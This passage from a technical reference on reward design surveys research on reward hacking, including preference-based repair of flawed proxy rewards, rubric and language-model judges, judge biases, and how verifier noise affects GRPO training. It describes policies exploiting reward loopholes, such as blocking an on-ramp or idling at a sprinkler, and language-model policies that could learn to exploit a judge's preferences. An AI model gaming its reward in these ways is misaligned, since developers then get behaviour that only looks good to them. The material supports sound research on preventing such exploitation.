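The method also handled a simple form of reward hacking. In one test, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain on the designer's map, so the designer's reward could have relied on either. On the new map, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The robot using inverse reward design went to a cell that both sensors identified as the target. In harder tests, where it received 50 raw measurements and had no label for lava, it still entered lava less often than the literal robot. Both robots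 did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the known types, because the classifier was fairly likely to label some lava as the target for the literal robot, and inverse reward design had to infer the possible rewards from the already sorted terrain.

A robot that avoids everything its designer didn't foresee also misses unexpected benefits. The method also has to solve a planning problem for many candidate rewards, and it works only if one of them is close to the true reward. The experiments used small grids and rewards that were weighted sums of features. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) builds on the idea by letting designers write a separate reward for each environment, then combining these rewards as separate pieces of evidence about the true one. Writing the separate rewards is easier than writing one that works everywhere.

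Inverse reward design assumes that the proxy works well at least in the environment the designer wrote it for. The proxy often fails there too, and then the developer needs new information from people.

### Correcting a proxy with preferences

When a proxy fails, designers usually watch what the policy does, edit the reward by hand and train again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate this loop. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the proxy and learns a correction g, so that the reward for a transition (a move from state s to s′ by action a) is

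r̂(s, a, s′) = r̂_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

g is a neural network that starts at zero. If the proxy is wrong about only a few transitions, g has much less to learn than a reward model that starts from nothing. Each round has three steps.

1. Train a policy on the current corrected reward. If the reward has a loophole, this policy will probably find it.
2. Run this policy and a separate reference policy, and ask which of two runs is better, one from each. The reference policy may imitate a few human demonstrations or follow simple rules, and it need not be good.
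3. Fit g to all the preferences so far, then return to step 1.

When PBRR fits g, it can correct a wrong ranking by raising the reward of the better run or lowering the reward of the worse one. Either change reduces the usual Bradley–Terry loss, so PBRR adds two penalties to it. The first penalizes any correction to either run in pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. The second applies to pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly and penalizes corrections to the better run only, which favors lowering the reward of the worse run. The penalties weaken as preferences accumulate, so the data can override them.

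This choice reflects how reward hacking usually happens. In most known cases, the proxy gives some behavior too much reward, and the policy learns to favor that behavior. Giving a mediocre action too little reward can do little harm or even help, as Shang and colleagues also found.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show the benefit in a deliberately simple problem, here with 100 actions. The proxy ranks action 1 first and action 100 second, but action 100 is actually best and action 2 is second best. The reference policy always picks action 2, so the first comparison is between actions 1 and 2, and the person prefers action 2. PBRR then lowers the reward of action 1, which leaves action 100 on top and solves the problem after one comparison. Raising the reward of action 2 instead would also have fit that comparison, but the resulting policy would have copied the reference. If pairs were chosen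 at random, it would take 50 comparisons on average just to include action 1.

The method can also get stuck on a policy that beats the reference but isn't the best possible, because the person's preferences then agree with the proxy and the penalties discourage any further change.

### What the theory and the benchmarks show

The paper's main theorem concerns regret, the true reward lost in a round by not using the best policies. It covers a version of PBRR that compares the trained policy with the reference only when that comparison is informative enough, and otherwise compares the two policies that differ most among those that might still be the best. When states and actions are finite and the true return is a weighted sum of known features, total regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so four times as many rounds lead to only about twice as much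 total regret.

This bound matches, up to constants, the bound for an earlier method that learns from preferences without a proxy. The theorem shows that PBRR's way of choosing comparisons does little harm, but it doesn't prove that starting from a proxy reduces the number of comparisons needed. The experiments leave out the fallback comparisons that the theorem requires. For the simpler version, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the final policy performs at least as well as the reference policy, given unlimited, error-free preferences.

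The evidence for a saving comes from four simulated tasks on which the proxy is known to fail.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | What a policy trained on it does |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low |
| Giving insulin to a diabetes patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
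| Merging traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Blocks the on-ramp so that highway traffic stays fast |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Counts tomatoes as watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there |

After two rounds, PBRR clearly beat every alternative on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, traffic, it only matched a method that learns a reward model from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks, and its policies outperformed the reference policies. The paper reports that PBRR needed "substantially fewer preferences" than learning from scratch, but shows this through learning curves and gives no overall ratio.

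The absolute number of comparisons was still large. Each round used 361 for traffic and tomatoes, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic, so two rounds took between 722 and 12,482, while the backflip described earlier needed 900 in total. Each result is an average of only three training runs. A program that knew the true reward supplied all the preferences, and whether people could judge such long sequences as reliably is an open question, particularly for insulin, where a single comparison covered up to 1,920 time steps.

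The tomato task shows why the alternatives struggled. The comparisons favored runs that visited more tomatoes, so after 1,800 of them, the method that learned a reward from scratch rewarded every visit to a tomato. Its policy therefore stayed at a single tomato, although the true reward counts only the first visit to each one. Another method learned a correction to the proxy but compared only runs of its own policy. These runs all went to the sprinkler, so the method could learn only to reward the few tomatoes on the way there. PBRR compared its policy's runs with those of a reference policy, which went to different places. A randomly initialized reference policy worked about as well, so the reference policy didn't need to be skilled.

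Removing the two penalties made training less stable and the results worse on every task. The repaired rewards also worked for new policies trained from scratch, but on the insulin task, performance fell when a new policy trained for much longer than the policies used during the repair.

### Combining a proxy with corrected actions

A preference shows that a run was bad but not what the policy should have done. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) have a labeler watch a short stretch of behaviour, pick a moment and name a better action. This is easier than demonstrating a whole task, and the labeler can skip stretches that look fine.

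ICoPro trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s. The policy picks the action with the highest estimate. ICoPro repeats three phases.

1. The policy acts, and the labeler corrects some of its actions.
2. The network trains on the corrections alone, until its top-rated action agrees with the labeler's often enough.
3. The network trains on the proxy reward by ordinary reinforcement learning, while a second loss keeps it close to the corrections.

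Training on the corrections uses a margin loss:

loss = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_L)

a_L is the labeler's action. The margin m(a) is zero for that action and a positive constant for all others. Suppose the margin is 1, the labeler says "brake", and the network rates braking at 4 and accelerating at 5. The loss is (5 + 1) − 4 = 2. It reaches zero only when braking leads every other action by at least 1.

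Labelers correct at most 1% of the policy's actions, so the third phase has to spread the effect of those corrections to other states. Reinforcement learning partly does this, because changing the estimate for one state changes the estimates for the states that lead to it. In states without a correction, ICoPro also applies the margin loss to the action that a slightly older copy of the network ranks highest, which keeps the policy from changing too quickly.

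In a simulated highway task, the researchers tried several proxies, from detailed rewards for speed and lane changes to just a penalty for crashing. With 1,500 corrections, ICoPro matched the labeler's performance with every proxy. Training on the proxy alone was unstable and often settled on poor driving. The Atari results, all with simulated labelers, were more mixed. The table gives average scores for four of the games.

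| Game | Labeler | Proxy alone | Corrections alone (best method) | Both | Both, fewer corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 66 | 2 | 25 | 62 | 61 |
| Frostbite | 5,648 | 2,766 | 3,410 | 4,818 | 3,368 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 | 17,863 |
| Alien | 2,909 | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 1,737 |

Combining the proxy with corrections helped most in Boxing. In Alien, the proxy added nothing when corrections were plentiful, and in Hero, adding a few corrections produced a worse policy than using the proxy alone. The Atari proxy was the sign of each change in the game score, and the simulated labelers had learned from the same proxy. These games therefore test whether corrections speed up learning more than whether they can fix a wrong goal. The highway task is a better test of whether corrections can fix a wrong goal because its labeler had learned from a different reward.

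Corrections and the proxy reward make up for different weaknesses in each other. Corrections steer the policy away from bad behavior that the proxy encourages, and towards good actions that a sparse proxy would take very long to reveal. The proxy covers the many states no labeler has reviewed, and it reduces the effect of bad corrections. When Jiang and colleagues replaced up to a quarter of the corrections with random actions, performance held up well. With half of them random, the policy did significantly better than the labeler it learned from.

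A small study with real people supports the same conclusion. With 500 human corrections, ICoPro scored 7.83 in Pong, while imitating the same corrections without a proxy scored −11.26. In the highway driving task, where the proxy only punished crashes, ICoPro's policy learned to overtake at high speed, which training on the proxy alone never achieved. The policy crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for imitation alone.

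These gains depend on the labeler and the proxy making different errors, because neither can correct an error they share. Jiang and colleagues leave open which kinds of error guarantee that combining the two signals helps.

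## Language models as judges and scoring by rubric

A hand-written proxy needs something a program can measure, such as speed or position. No program can measure whether medical advice is sound or a paper's introduction is well written. A reward model can learn to score such answers, but usually only after people have made thousands of comparisons. Developers who want to start sooner use an existing language model as the judge and give it the prompt, the answer and grading instructions.

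### Grades, choices and rubrics

The simplest instruction is to grade each answer from 1 to 10. This takes one call to the judge per answer, but the instruction leaves the meaning of a 7 up to the judge. Wolfe warns in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that judges may also favor certain scores. If every answer to a prompt gets a 7, that prompt gives GRPO no training signal.

A judge can also choose the better of two answers, as human raters do, and an answer's reward can be the share of comparisons it wins. This takes more calls to the judge than scoring each answer separately. Comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 calls, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

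With a rubric, the judge checks an answer against a list of criteria written for that prompt, such as "recommends a safe dose". Each check is a narrower question than "how good is this answer?", and a developer can see which checks an answer failed. If the judge marks every item in a separate call, scoring 16 answers on a rubric of seven or eight items takes about 120 calls.

### From a rubric to a reward

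Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the marks into a reward by taking a weighted average:

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of item j, and cⱼ is 1 if answer y to prompt x satisfies the item and 0 if it doesn't. A rubric whose only item is "the final answer is correct" gives the same reward as an ordinary verifier.

One question in their medical data set is how much sodium bicarbonate to give, in the first four hours, to a 65-kilogram patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for dissolved salts), but the reference answer is to give only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can harm the patient.

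The rubric for this question has seven items. Suppose answer A calculates 780 mEq correctly and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq, explains why, and warns against overcorrection, but shows no calculation.

| Item | Label | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | Essential | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | no | yes |
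| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq | Important | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Says that the base deficit calls for caution | Optional | 0.3 | no | no |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | no | yes |

The weights add up to 5.3, so answer A scores 2.4 / 5.3 = 0.45 and answer B scores 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49. The safer answer, B, scores only 0.04 higher, although answer A recommends about five times the reference dose.

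Small changes to the weights can reverse this order. The data set also gives each item its own number, from 5 for each essential item down to −1 for falling into the pitfall. With those numbers, answer A earns 5 + 3 + 3 − 1 = 10 points and answer B earns 5 + 4 = 9, so training would make the overdose more likely. The result also depends on how strictly the judge reads an item. In full, the fourth item requires a note about the lower dose as well as the calculation, so a strict judge would fail answer A on it and lower A's reward to 0.32 under the weights in the table.

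A weighted sum lets an answer make up for a dangerous error, such as a wrong dose, with points for harmless details. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric, including the labels, and asking for a single grade from 1 to 10. The judge can then treat the error as decisive. The single grade worked better overall than the fixed weights, which they call brittle, but it makes the reward harder to inspect.

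Rubrics for other fields can be just as specific. Scale AI's rubric for a tax case included items on whether the answer applies the right section of West Virginia's code and whether it explains that the disputed service was inventory counting, not data processing.

### What rubrics add to a plain judge

Writing a rubric for every prompt by hand would take experts a lot of time. Gunjal and colleagues instead had language models write the rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. For each question, the model was given a reference answer as a substitute for expert knowledge. The rubrics averaged 7.5 items.

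The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per prompt and using GPT-4o-mini, a small model, as the judge. They tested the trained models on HealthBench, which has 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and on GPQA-Diamond, which has hard multiple-choice science questions. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms, than training on a plain grade from 1 to 10. A fixed list of generic items such as "response is concise" did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

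A smaller experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Judge's grade from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's grade, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
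| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with the plain judge, showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and giving it a rubric written without the reference answer raised it by 8.1. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" the judge with a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. A rubric written from the reference answer raised the score by 12 points, so the expert knowledge in that answer accounts for a substantial part of the gain.

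The details of the rubric mattered less. In another comparison, keeping only the essential items lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, but removing the pitfall items changed nothing, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models write poor pitfall items because writing them requires predicting which mistakes the policy will make.

GPT-4o-mini scored both the training answers and the HealthBench test answers, so some of the improvement on HealthBench may reflect that judge's biases. GPQA-Diamond is better evidence because its questions have answer keys, and the gain there was much smaller.

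Rubrics can also supplement a check for correctness. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone.

### Rubrics built from outside evidence

Many open-ended questions have no reference answer from which to write a rubric. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents DR-Rubric, a method in which a model gathers evidence from outside sources and then writes the criteria from that evidence. The criteria can then cover facts that the model would not have recalled by itself.

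With only 1,000 to 3,000 training examples, DR-Rubric produced 8-billion-parameter models that were competitive on six benchmarks. The policy's strengths depended on which model wrote the rubrics. Rubrics from GPT-5 gave the broadest coverage on tasks that involve using tools, while rubrics from Gemini gave the most even results across tasks. In another version, the model in training wrote its own rubrics, and it matched or beat models trained on the rubrics that came with the benchmarks. But training became unstable past a recommended stopping point.

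*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a similar method for training models to write research reports. The judge marks each item from 0 to 4 instead of pass or fail, which gives partial credit, and the weighted average of these marks becomes one part of a larger reward:

R = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search

A report that meets none of the rubric items can still earn up to 0.5 from the other three parts. But under GRPO, the format reward cancels out once every report has the right format.

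A rubric item cancels out in the same way if all 16 answers pass it or all 16 fail it. It then doesn't help to rank them, however important it is. Scale Labs found that this happens to many important items during training, because the policy already satisfies them or can't yet do so. Its method, POW3R, keeps the original rubric as the goal but temporarily gives more weight to the items that separate the current answers. POW3R won 24 of 30 comparisons across three starting models and several measures. Other methods change the items themselves during training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that this beat fixed rubrics on medical tasks.

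### Order, length and a taste for machine-written text

Judges also respond to things that have nothing to do with quality. According to Wolfe, a judge may favor the answer it reads first, the longer answer or an answer it wrote itself, and it may grade poorly on problems it can't solve.

The effect of answer order is the easiest to remove. The developer has the judge make each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and averages the two verdicts. If the judge always picks whichever answer comes first, each answer wins once and the comparison counts as a tie. The two calls then give no information about which answer is better, but they don't teach the policy a false preference. The effect of length is more serious because the policy can learn to write longer answers.

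Researchers at Meta tested judges after controlling for both. They described the experiment in a September 2026 blog post, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. The researchers took well-regarded academic papers, removed one section from each, such as the abstract or the conclusion, and had a model write a replacement. A judge then compared the replacement with the original. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges.

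In early tests that gave no instructions about length, the replacements were two to three times as long as the originals, according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a report on the blog post. For the main test, the researchers asked the writers to stay within about 15% of the original length, and they scored every pair in both orders. The judges still preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged, so neither order nor a large difference in length can explain the preference.

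A standard rubric made the result worse. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 write instructions for generating a rubric for each missing section, and with these rubrics the machine-written version scored higher in every comparison. Novaknown reports that Meta attributes this to the early rubrics penalizing experts for leaving things out on purpose and rewarding models for covering everything.

Rubrics may have helped in the medical work because a good medical answer consists largely of specific facts and warnings, so a list of things to include captures much of its quality. A good introduction also depends on what the writer omits, and a model can include everything on a long list without writing well. Another possible reason is that Gunjal and colleagues showed their rubric writers a reference answer, while Meta's standard rubrics came from a paper with the expert's section removed.

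Li and colleagues also measured how much less a model improves when a judge does checking that a program could do. In a separate project, they generated multi-turn coding tasks for training a 4-billion-parameter model and kept only those that a weak model usually failed and a stronger one usually solved. When they checked the solutions by running tests, training raised the model's average score on a set of coding benchmarks from 21.0 to 34.0. When a judge instead compared the solutions with a known correct one, the score reached only 25.0. The judge only selected tasks and did not supply the reward, but its mistakes still removed more than two-thirds of the gain.

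### Learning a rubric from expert writing

Published papers contain plenty of expert writing, so Li and colleagues used it to correct the judge without collecting new labels. They assumed that the expert's section should score higher than the model's and searched for grading instructions that produce this result.

1. A language model uses the current instructions to write a rubric for each paper, and a judge scores both sections with it.
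2. A second model, the optimizer, sees the average gap between the expert's score and the model's, along with the examples on which the model's section won.
3. The optimizer rewrites the instructions to widen the gap, with a limit on their length so that it can't simply keep adding criteria.

On papers that the optimizer had not seen, the average gap started at −4.2 points, in favor of the machine-written text, and peaked at +2.76 after five revisions. Most of the change came from lower marks for the model, whose average fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the experts' average rose from 3.4 to 5.0. This first test was small. Novaknown counts 52 sections from 13 papers, with five of the papers used for validation.

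The researchers then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the learned rubrics. When the model improved, they learned new rubrics against its latest writing and trained it again. Novaknown reports the scores on a scale where human writing gets 10. For paper sections, the trained model scored 9.60 on the least favorable of three learned rubrics. For stories, its score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, while the best other model scored 6.8. For Wikipedia articles, its score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9.

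These scores depend on rubrics that Meta made, and the researchers acknowledge that the rubrics may favor their own model. A rubric that separates experts' texts from models' texts may depend on signs of who wrote a text as well as how good it is. Li and colleagues told the optimizer to look for "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", but it succeeds by widening the gap between experts and models, whatever the reason.

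Only people can settle whether the writing improved, and there were just 38 human judgments, according to Novaknown. In 18 of them, the researchers compared versions of sections from their own papers without knowing which model wrote which, and they chose the trained model's version over the untrained model's 16 times. In the other 20, readers compared stories and chose the trained model's 19 times. These results are very unlikely to be luck, so training on these rubrics probably improved the writing. But all 38 judgments compared the trained model with the untrained one, not with an expert or a stronger model, so they offer little support for the claim by Jason Weston, one of the researchers, that "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)".

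### Checking a judge before training

Meta's comparison of experts with models needs no training run, so it can reveal a bad judge before anyone uses that judge in training. Gunjal and colleagues ran a similar test on about 3,000 HealthBench prompts. For each prompt, they took an answer that a practitioner had approved, made a worse copy, and measured how often the judge scored the approved answer higher. Rubrics made judges of every size more accurate, and small judges improved the most. Rubrics written without a reference answer helped less.

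A test with planted errors shows whether a judge detects those errors, but a policy will make mistakes that the tester didn't think of. A developer should therefore also test the judge on the policy's own answers, and for many tasks expert opinion is the only standard for judging these. The developer then has to compare the judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other.

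Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, did this for choosing between AI safety research proposals, a task where a score would be very useful. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. At first the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, and others had misread a proposal.

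Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Among the revised preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, agreement was 68%. It rose to an estimated 77% when only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points were kept. In that estimate, the two scores in a pair may come from different researchers. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

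The best model, Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points, and Fable 5 and almost all the other models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

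Such a judge would probably be right less than 60% of the time when used as a reward for training. The 92 pairs are the clear cases, whereas answers sampled from one policy often differ only slightly. GRPO also compares answers to the same prompt, and models seem to do worse on these comparisons. Fable 5 was right on 69% of 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. If those pairs belong to the 92, it was right on only about four of the remaining 18, whose proposals answered the same prompt. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, on same-prompt pairs, models pay too much attention to how directly a proposal answers the question. Eighteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but a policy could easily learn to exploit this preference.

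A reader of *TASTE* objected on LessWrong that neither the people nor the model judging the proposals had enough opportunity to think. The reader estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model used few tokens and could not search the web. More time might improve both the human labels and the model's judgments, so a developer should try a more thorough judge before giving up on the task.

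Models do much better at research when an experiment can supply the score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them design experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. To reach the same result, the best experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing for their experiments as the best model, Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is compatible with the TASTE result, because TASTE measures how well models judge proposals rather than how well they do research. But a single attempt in TasteVal could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. Few developers could afford that for each of 16 answers to every prompt, so a judge remains tempting even where experiments could score the answers.

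## How accurate a signal must be for learning to move the right way

The best judge in the test on AI safety proposals agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, which seems low for a training signal. *Rate or Fate?* derives exactly how reliable a yes-or-no verifier must be for GRPO training to improve the policy on average.

### The condition for a yes-or-no verifier

Let p be the share of the policy's answers that are bad. The verifier passes good answers at the true positive rate, TPR, and bad answers at the false positive rate, FPR. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0, so the average reward is

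q = (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR = TPR − Jp

where J is Youden's index, TPR − FPR. The standard deviation of a reward that is always 0 or 1 is s = √(q(1 − q)). GRPO subtracts q from each reward and divides by s, which gives these average advantages in a large group:

good answers: (TPR − q) / s = Jp / s

bad answers: (FPR − q) / s = −J(1 − p) / s

The gap between them is J / s. Since s is positive, learning moves the right way when J is positive, does not move when J is zero, and moves the wrong way when J is negative.

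Suppose 80% of the answers are bad, and the verifier passes 70% of good answers and 40% of bad ones.

| | This verifier | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
| J | 0.3 | 1 |
| Average reward | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Average advantage of a good answer | +0.48 | +2.0 |
| Average advantage of a bad answer | −0.12 | −0.5 |
| Gap | 0.60 | 2.5 |

About 70% of the answers this verifier passes are bad. Training on them still helps, because good answers make up 30% of those it passes but only 20% of all answers.

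Accuracy is a poor guide to whether learning will move the right way. The verifier in the example judges 62% of the answers correctly. One that rejected every answer would judge 80% correctly, but the model would learn nothing from it because its J is zero.

The calculation also works for graded scores, such as those from a rubric, if J is replaced by the average score of good answers minus the average score of bad ones. A judge that picks a good answer over a bad one 60% of the time has a J of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it could be good enough to train on if its mistakes were random.

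### From the gap to the speed of learning

To turn the gap into a speed, *Rate or Fate?* considers a policy that chooses between one good and one bad answer. With a learning rate η, each update changes the share of bad answers by about

Δp = −η × (J / s) × p²(1 − p)²

One factor of p(1 − p) comes from averaging the update over both answers, and the other comes from converting a change in the model's parameters into a change in probability. In the example, the policy improves about 24% (0.60 / 2.5) as fast as it would with a perfect verifier. Progress is slow when nearly all answers are good or nearly all are bad, and it stops if the policy never gives a good answer.

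*Rate or Fate?* tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. A program ran each solution against unit tests, then flipped some of the results at random. The researchers trained five models at each setting for 1,410 steps, with groups of eight answers and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

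| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Learning changed direction at J = 0, as predicted. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly steep compared with the modest gains at J = 0.3. The paper suggests that a worsening model may write longer answers. Answers over the length limit automatically score zero, even if they would have been correct, so J may have fallen further during training.

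The two settings with J = 0.3 gave different results because they differ in s. On a problem where 13% of the answers are good, false negatives alone leave few passes, so s is small and the gap is 1.55. With false positives alone, most answers pass, and the gap is 0.68. The benefit of the larger gap shrinks with groups of only eight answers, because 73% of groups in the first case contain no passes and provide no learning signal. Still, when good answers are rare, learning should be faster with a strict verifier than with a lenient one that has the same J.

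Late in training, the theory predicts the opposite. When nearly all answers are good, most rejections are false negatives, and they hide the few bad answers that remain. After t steps, the share of bad answers is proportional to 1/t, compared with 1/t² without false negatives. *Rate or Fate?* cites this prediction in support of its finding that false negatives did less harm, but the prediction conflicts with that finding.

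### Whether noise changes only the speed

In the idealized model, training with any positive J eventually reaches the same result as training with a perfect verifier. The experiment can't confirm this, because accuracy was still rising at every positive J when training ended. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the claim on school mathematics problems with two smaller Qwen2.5 models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. It added false positives and false negatives, then increased compute by sampling more answers per question. The loss in accuracy persisted even with substantially more compute, which is evidence that larger groups don't make up for verifier errors. The paper didn't test whether much longer training would.

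With a KL penalty, the loss in performance from verifier errors is permanent even in theory. Under the penalized objective from the beginning of this reference, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a good answer by e^(J/β). Suppose the policy starts with 20% good answers and β is 0.2. A perfect verifier would raise the share to 97%, but one with J = 0.3 would raise it only to 53%, and further training would not help. With the β of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, both shares would exceed 99%. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for GRPO itself, that random errors strictly lower the final success rate under a KL penalty.

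A positive J doesn't guarantee that real training will succeed, because models also differ in ways that J doesn't capture. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that flipped the rewards on a random share of mathematics questions. With 40% flipped (J = 0.2), Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, close to the 75.9% it reached without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped (J = 0.4).

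Measured values of J for actual verifiers are usually well above zero.

| Verifier | Task | False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | Mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | Gupta and Joshi |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Language model as verifier | Mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | Gupta and Joshi |
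| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programming | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 | El Mansouri and colleagues |

El Mansouri and colleagues measured false positive rates on correct answers they had made wrong, for instance by changing a number. A policy's own mistakes may be more convincing, in which case the real J is lower.

### Flipping whole groups or single answers

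The same error rate can do more or less harm depending on which rewards are wrong together. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compared four patterns of error on short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed. With a given probability, the researchers flipped single test results, all the results of one answer, one test's results for every answer in the group, or all the results in the group.

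Flipping a whole group does the least damage to the comparison between answers. In the earlier group of eight, the two good answers had advantages of +1.73 and the six bad ones −0.58. After a flip, the bad answers pass and the good ones fail. The standard deviation stays the same, so the advantages become −1.73 and +0.58, exactly the old ones with the sign reversed. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is

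(1 − f) × A + f × (−A) = (1 − 2f) × A

With f = 10%, 80% of every advantage survives on average, and the proportions between answers stay the same.

Flipping rewards individually can also create differences where none exist. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are bad. Flipping the whole group gives each of them a reward of 1, so the advantages are still zero. But if each answer's reward flips separately with a probability of 10%, there is a 57% chance that at least one bad answer gets a reward of 1. If exactly one does, its advantage is +2.65, even though it is also a bad answer. These errors push the updates in random directions and should average out, but they make the updates noisier.

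Plesner and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, with 10% noise of each kind. The scores below are average rewards, measured with correctly run tests, on 90 held-out problems at the end of training.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for every answer | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
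| Single test results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

In both models, noise shared by the whole group did less harm than noise on individual answers. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two training runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The more detailed experiments on whole-group flips used three to six runs of Qwen3 8B per noise rate. The model scored 0.487 before training. The scores in the next table average two evaluations from late in training, and the intervals show variation between runs.

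| Share of groups flipped | Score | Change from no noise, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | | |
| 5% | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 15% | 0.885 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 25% | 0.876 | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

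With up to 20% noise, the average loss was less than one point, but the intervals include losses of three or four. Even with 40% noise, the model ended far above its starting score. Some of the improvement at every noise level may come from better formatting, because an answer without a proper code block received a reward of −0.25, and the noise never changed this penalty. With 50% noise, the test results carry no information, yet the runs still peaked at 0.599 on average before many of them deteriorated. The model probably learned to present code properly in those runs.

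These errors were also milder than most real ones because the researchers drew them again each time a problem came up. If a verifier always misjudges the same problem, the policy gets no correct rewards on that problem to offset the wrong ones.

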